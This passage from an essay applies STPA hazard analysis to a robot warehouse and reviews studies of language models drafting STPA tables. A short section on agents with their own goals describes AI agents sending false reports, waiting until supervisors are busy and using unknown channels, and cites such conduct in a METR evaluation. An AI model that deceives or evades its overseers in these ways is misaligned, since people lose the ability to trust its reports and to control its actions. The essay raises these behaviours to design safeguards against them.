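Neither Abdulkhaleq and Wagner nor Sulaman and colleagues counted accidents. An extra scenario prevents an accident only if it could happen in practice, the engineers would not have dealt with it anyway, the owner changes the design, and the change works. A method that produces more scenarios may therefore not prevent more accidents, and trivial scenarios can take time away from serious ones.

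Measuring the effect on accidents would take a very large study. Suppose that a warehouse using FMEA has one serious accident every ten years on average, and that STPA would halve this rate. Researchers would need about 470 warehouse-years of operation with each method to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. They could follow 47 warehouses per method for ten years, but the agents would probably change many times in that period.

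Near misses provide evidence sooner. Gate and robot commands overlapped about once every 20 hours in the original aisle, so warehouse staff could see within a couple of weeks whether a redesign had stopped the overlaps. Researchers could also give analysts the design of a system that later had an accident, without telling them about the accident, and see whether they find its cause. The case would have to be obscure, because many safety analysts already know what happened at Überlingen.

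### Objections and replies

#### Different analysts, different results

Carlucci and colleagues reply that differences between analysts are normal for qualitative safety methods. This is a fair defence when comparing the method with other qualitative methods, but it doesn't help a company that has only one analysis and can't tell what another analyst would have found. For a serious hazard, the reviewer can ask a second analyst to draw the control structure independently. This takes much less time than repeating the whole analysis, and it can reveal disagreements about who controls what, which affect every later step.

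#### Completeness

Nobody can prove that an analysis is complete, because the analyst may have overlooked a context or a controller. Older methods such as FMEA and fault tree analysis have the same problem, since an analyst can omit a failure.

Comparing two independent analyses gives a rough estimate of how many scenarios both missed. Suppose one analyst finds 24 scenarios, another finds 20, and 12 appear on both lists. The second analyst has found half of the first analyst's scenarios. If the second analyst also found half of all scenarios, there are about 40. The two lists contain 32 different scenarios, so about eight are still missing. The true number is probably higher, because both analysts are likely to notice the obvious scenarios, which increases the overlap.

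#### No probabilities

An FMEA often ranks the problems it finds, but STPA has no step for this. A manager who can fix only five of 80 problems needs a way to choose. But rankings can mislead. In Sulaman and colleagues' FMEA, the analyst scored each problem out of five for severity, probability and difficulty of detection, then multiplied the scores. A failure to switch from automatic to manual braking scored 5 × 4 × 4 = 80. An attacker impersonating a measuring device scored 5 × 1 × 3 = 15, because the analyst considered an attack very unlikely. That judgement could quickly become wrong if someone found an easy way to carry out the attack.

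Carlucci and colleagues could not calculate the probability of people losing control of an AI system. They explain that there is no established way to divide the path to such a loss into measurable steps, no catastrophic case from which to estimate a base rate, and no mature test of how likely models are to behave in the relevant ways. Without such data, the analyst can rank scenarios by severity and by how many independent safeguards would still have to fail. Where data exist, the analyst can quantify a scenario after identifying it. For example, the estimate of one overlap every 20 hours required only the agents' response times and the number of requests.

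#### Growth with the number of agents

*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a small system with 20 commands. With four types of unsafe action per command and four types of scenario per unsafe action, the system could have 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. At 15 minutes each, the scenarios alone would take 80 hours.

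In this calculation, the number of scenarios grows in proportion to the number of commands, at 16 per command, although Raeisdanaei and colleagues warn of exponential growth. The number of combinations of commands grows faster. Going from ten agents to twenty, with five commands each, doubles the number of commands but roughly quadruples the number of cross-agent pairs, from 1,125 to 4,750.

Kopeikin's use of abstraction reduces this work. Fleming and colleagues point out that the analyst can also stop looking for more detailed causes once an effective safeguard covers them all. In the redesigned aisle, the gate stays locked while a robot can move, regardless of why the access agent requests that it open. The analyst can therefore spend less time on the agent's possible mistakes and more on the lock. If the lock later proves unreliable, the analyst will have to go back to those mistakes.

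#### Agents with their own ends

The table of unsafe control actions does not depend on an agent's motives. The entry "The access agent opens the gate while a robot is moving" covers both an agent that misreads the board and one that opens the gate deliberately. The control structure is more vulnerable, because an agent pursuing its own goals might send false reports, wait until the supervisor is busy or use an unknown channel, as OpenAI's agents did in the evaluation that METR investigated.

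The analyst can treat every report the agent writes as possibly false. The designers can then use devices that the agent can't alter, such as the permit controller, to enforce critical constraints. STPA helps them decide which constraints need this protection, but a fixed diagram can't show every way a capable agent might get around those constraints. Testers can look for ways around the devices, but they may miss some.

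### When another method fits better

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) suits a process with a precise specification. A team, usually of five or six people, asks how each part of the process could deviate from the design and what would follow. For the station that charges the robots' batteries, the team could ask what happens if the current is too high, is absent or flows for too long. Carlucci and colleagues did not use HAZOP for their AI developer because the method assumes clearly defined processes and does not account for an adversary.

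FRAM is a better choice when people's everyday work might gradually weaken a safeguard, provided the analyst can observe that work. FMEA and fault trees are still useful for parts that wear out, such as the gate lock, and can complement an STPA of the whole aisle.

A quantitative model is best for comparing designs when events are frequent enough to measure. For example, the warehouse could use records of robot and worker requests to decide whether a separate path would save enough waiting time to justify its cost. Rare events are harder to model, but sometimes there are enough related data to do so. Carlucci and colleagues mention that the organisation SaferAI has modelled the misuse of AI for cyberattacks, for which it could draw on a standard catalogue of attack steps and decades of information about real attacks.

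### Drafts by language models

STPA involves a lot of repetitive writing, which language models can do quickly. According to Raeisdanaei and colleagues, two earlier studies found that half or fewer of the models' outputs were correct. In their own experiment, they gave GPT-4o a diagram of an aircraft's braking system and lists of losses and hazards, and asked for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios. People familiar with STPA rated 39 of the unsafe control actions and 49 of the scenarios correct and useful.

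The result for scenarios is less impressive than it looks. The diagram showed an aircraft's brakes, but the list of hazards included examples from other systems, and 22 of the 50 scenarios concerned these hazards. One described a satellite communication error that prevented the collection of scientific data. The raters accepted all 22. Without them, only 27 of the 50 scenarios count as correct and useful. The braking example also came from Leveson and Thomas's published handbook, so GPT-4o may have seen it in training. The ratings also don't show what the drafts left out.

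GPT-4o was more helpful in checking which hazards could lead to which losses. Across 75 pairs from the handbook, it identified every link that Leveson and Thomas had marked. It also found at least one they had missed, which is that exposing someone other than a patient to radiation could lead to physical injury. But in the radiation example, half of the links it suggested were not in the handbook, so a person still had to check them.

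A model can also produce far more material than people can assess. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) used GPT-4o to help analyse an application that recommends hiking trails. The model produced 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, and analysing all the losses took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. A person spending five minutes on each hazard would need about 97 hours to read them all. With human supervision, the model merged the hazards into 50, still five times the upper limit that Leveson and Thomas recommend.

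Some results were valuable. Hong and colleagues say they would not have anticipated the hazard of recommending trails in ecologically sensitive areas or in dangerous conditions. But another entry, that the system has no central dashboard, described a missing solution more than a dangerous state. Developers still had to judge which hazards mattered and which safeguards were practical.

The July 2026 study *Who Analyses the Analyser?* tested a tool that divides the work between a language model and conventional software. The model describes the losses, hazards and control structure. For each command, the software then creates an entry for every type of unsafe action, and the model must fill in each entry or explain why it doesn't apply. This prevents the model from skipping a type, but if the model omits a controller from the control structure, the software creates no entries for it. The researchers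 also used the tool to analyse itself.

| What the researchers measured | Result | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe control actions that five models found in three physical systems | Average of 45 to 183 per system, depending on the model | A longer list may not be a better one |
| Fully safe answers to 20 requests designed to cause mistakes, such as inventing a safety standard | 10% without special instructions, 80% with 21 rules for STPA | The researchers wrote both the rules and the scoring guide |
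| How many of eight principles for governing the tool appeared in its analysis of itself | All eight with a stronger pair of models, three with a weaker pair | The instructions already contained the principles, and a keyword search did the counting |

The software caught eight incomplete answers from one model, DeepSeek-V3, and recorded them as "not applicable" with a note in its log. A reviewer has to read those notes to tell an incomplete answer from a considered judgement. An early version of the tool also reported total disagreement between models that had merely given the same controllers different names.

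An early finding did not hold up when the researchers repeated the test with fixed settings. In an exploratory run, the tool had seemed to cover all eight governing principles only with the fullest instructions. In the repeated test, it covered three with the fullest instructions and six with none. The length of the system's description also affected the result. With the same components and instructions, the tool covered three principles when given a 227-word description and all eight when given a 490-word description. A reviewer should therefore ask for several runs and for the exact description the model received.

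No safety engineers independently scored the tool's analyses, so the study can't show how they compare with an expert's. The researchers require a qualified person to review the drafts, which may omit hazards specific to a field or contain incorrect severity ratings.

Before reading a draft, the reviewer should list the controllers they expect to find, so that the model's list doesn't limit what they look for. The reviewer can also test the model with a description of the aisle that omits who repairs the robots. If the draft doesn't mention this gap, the analyst should draw the control structure without the model and use the model only for the later tables.
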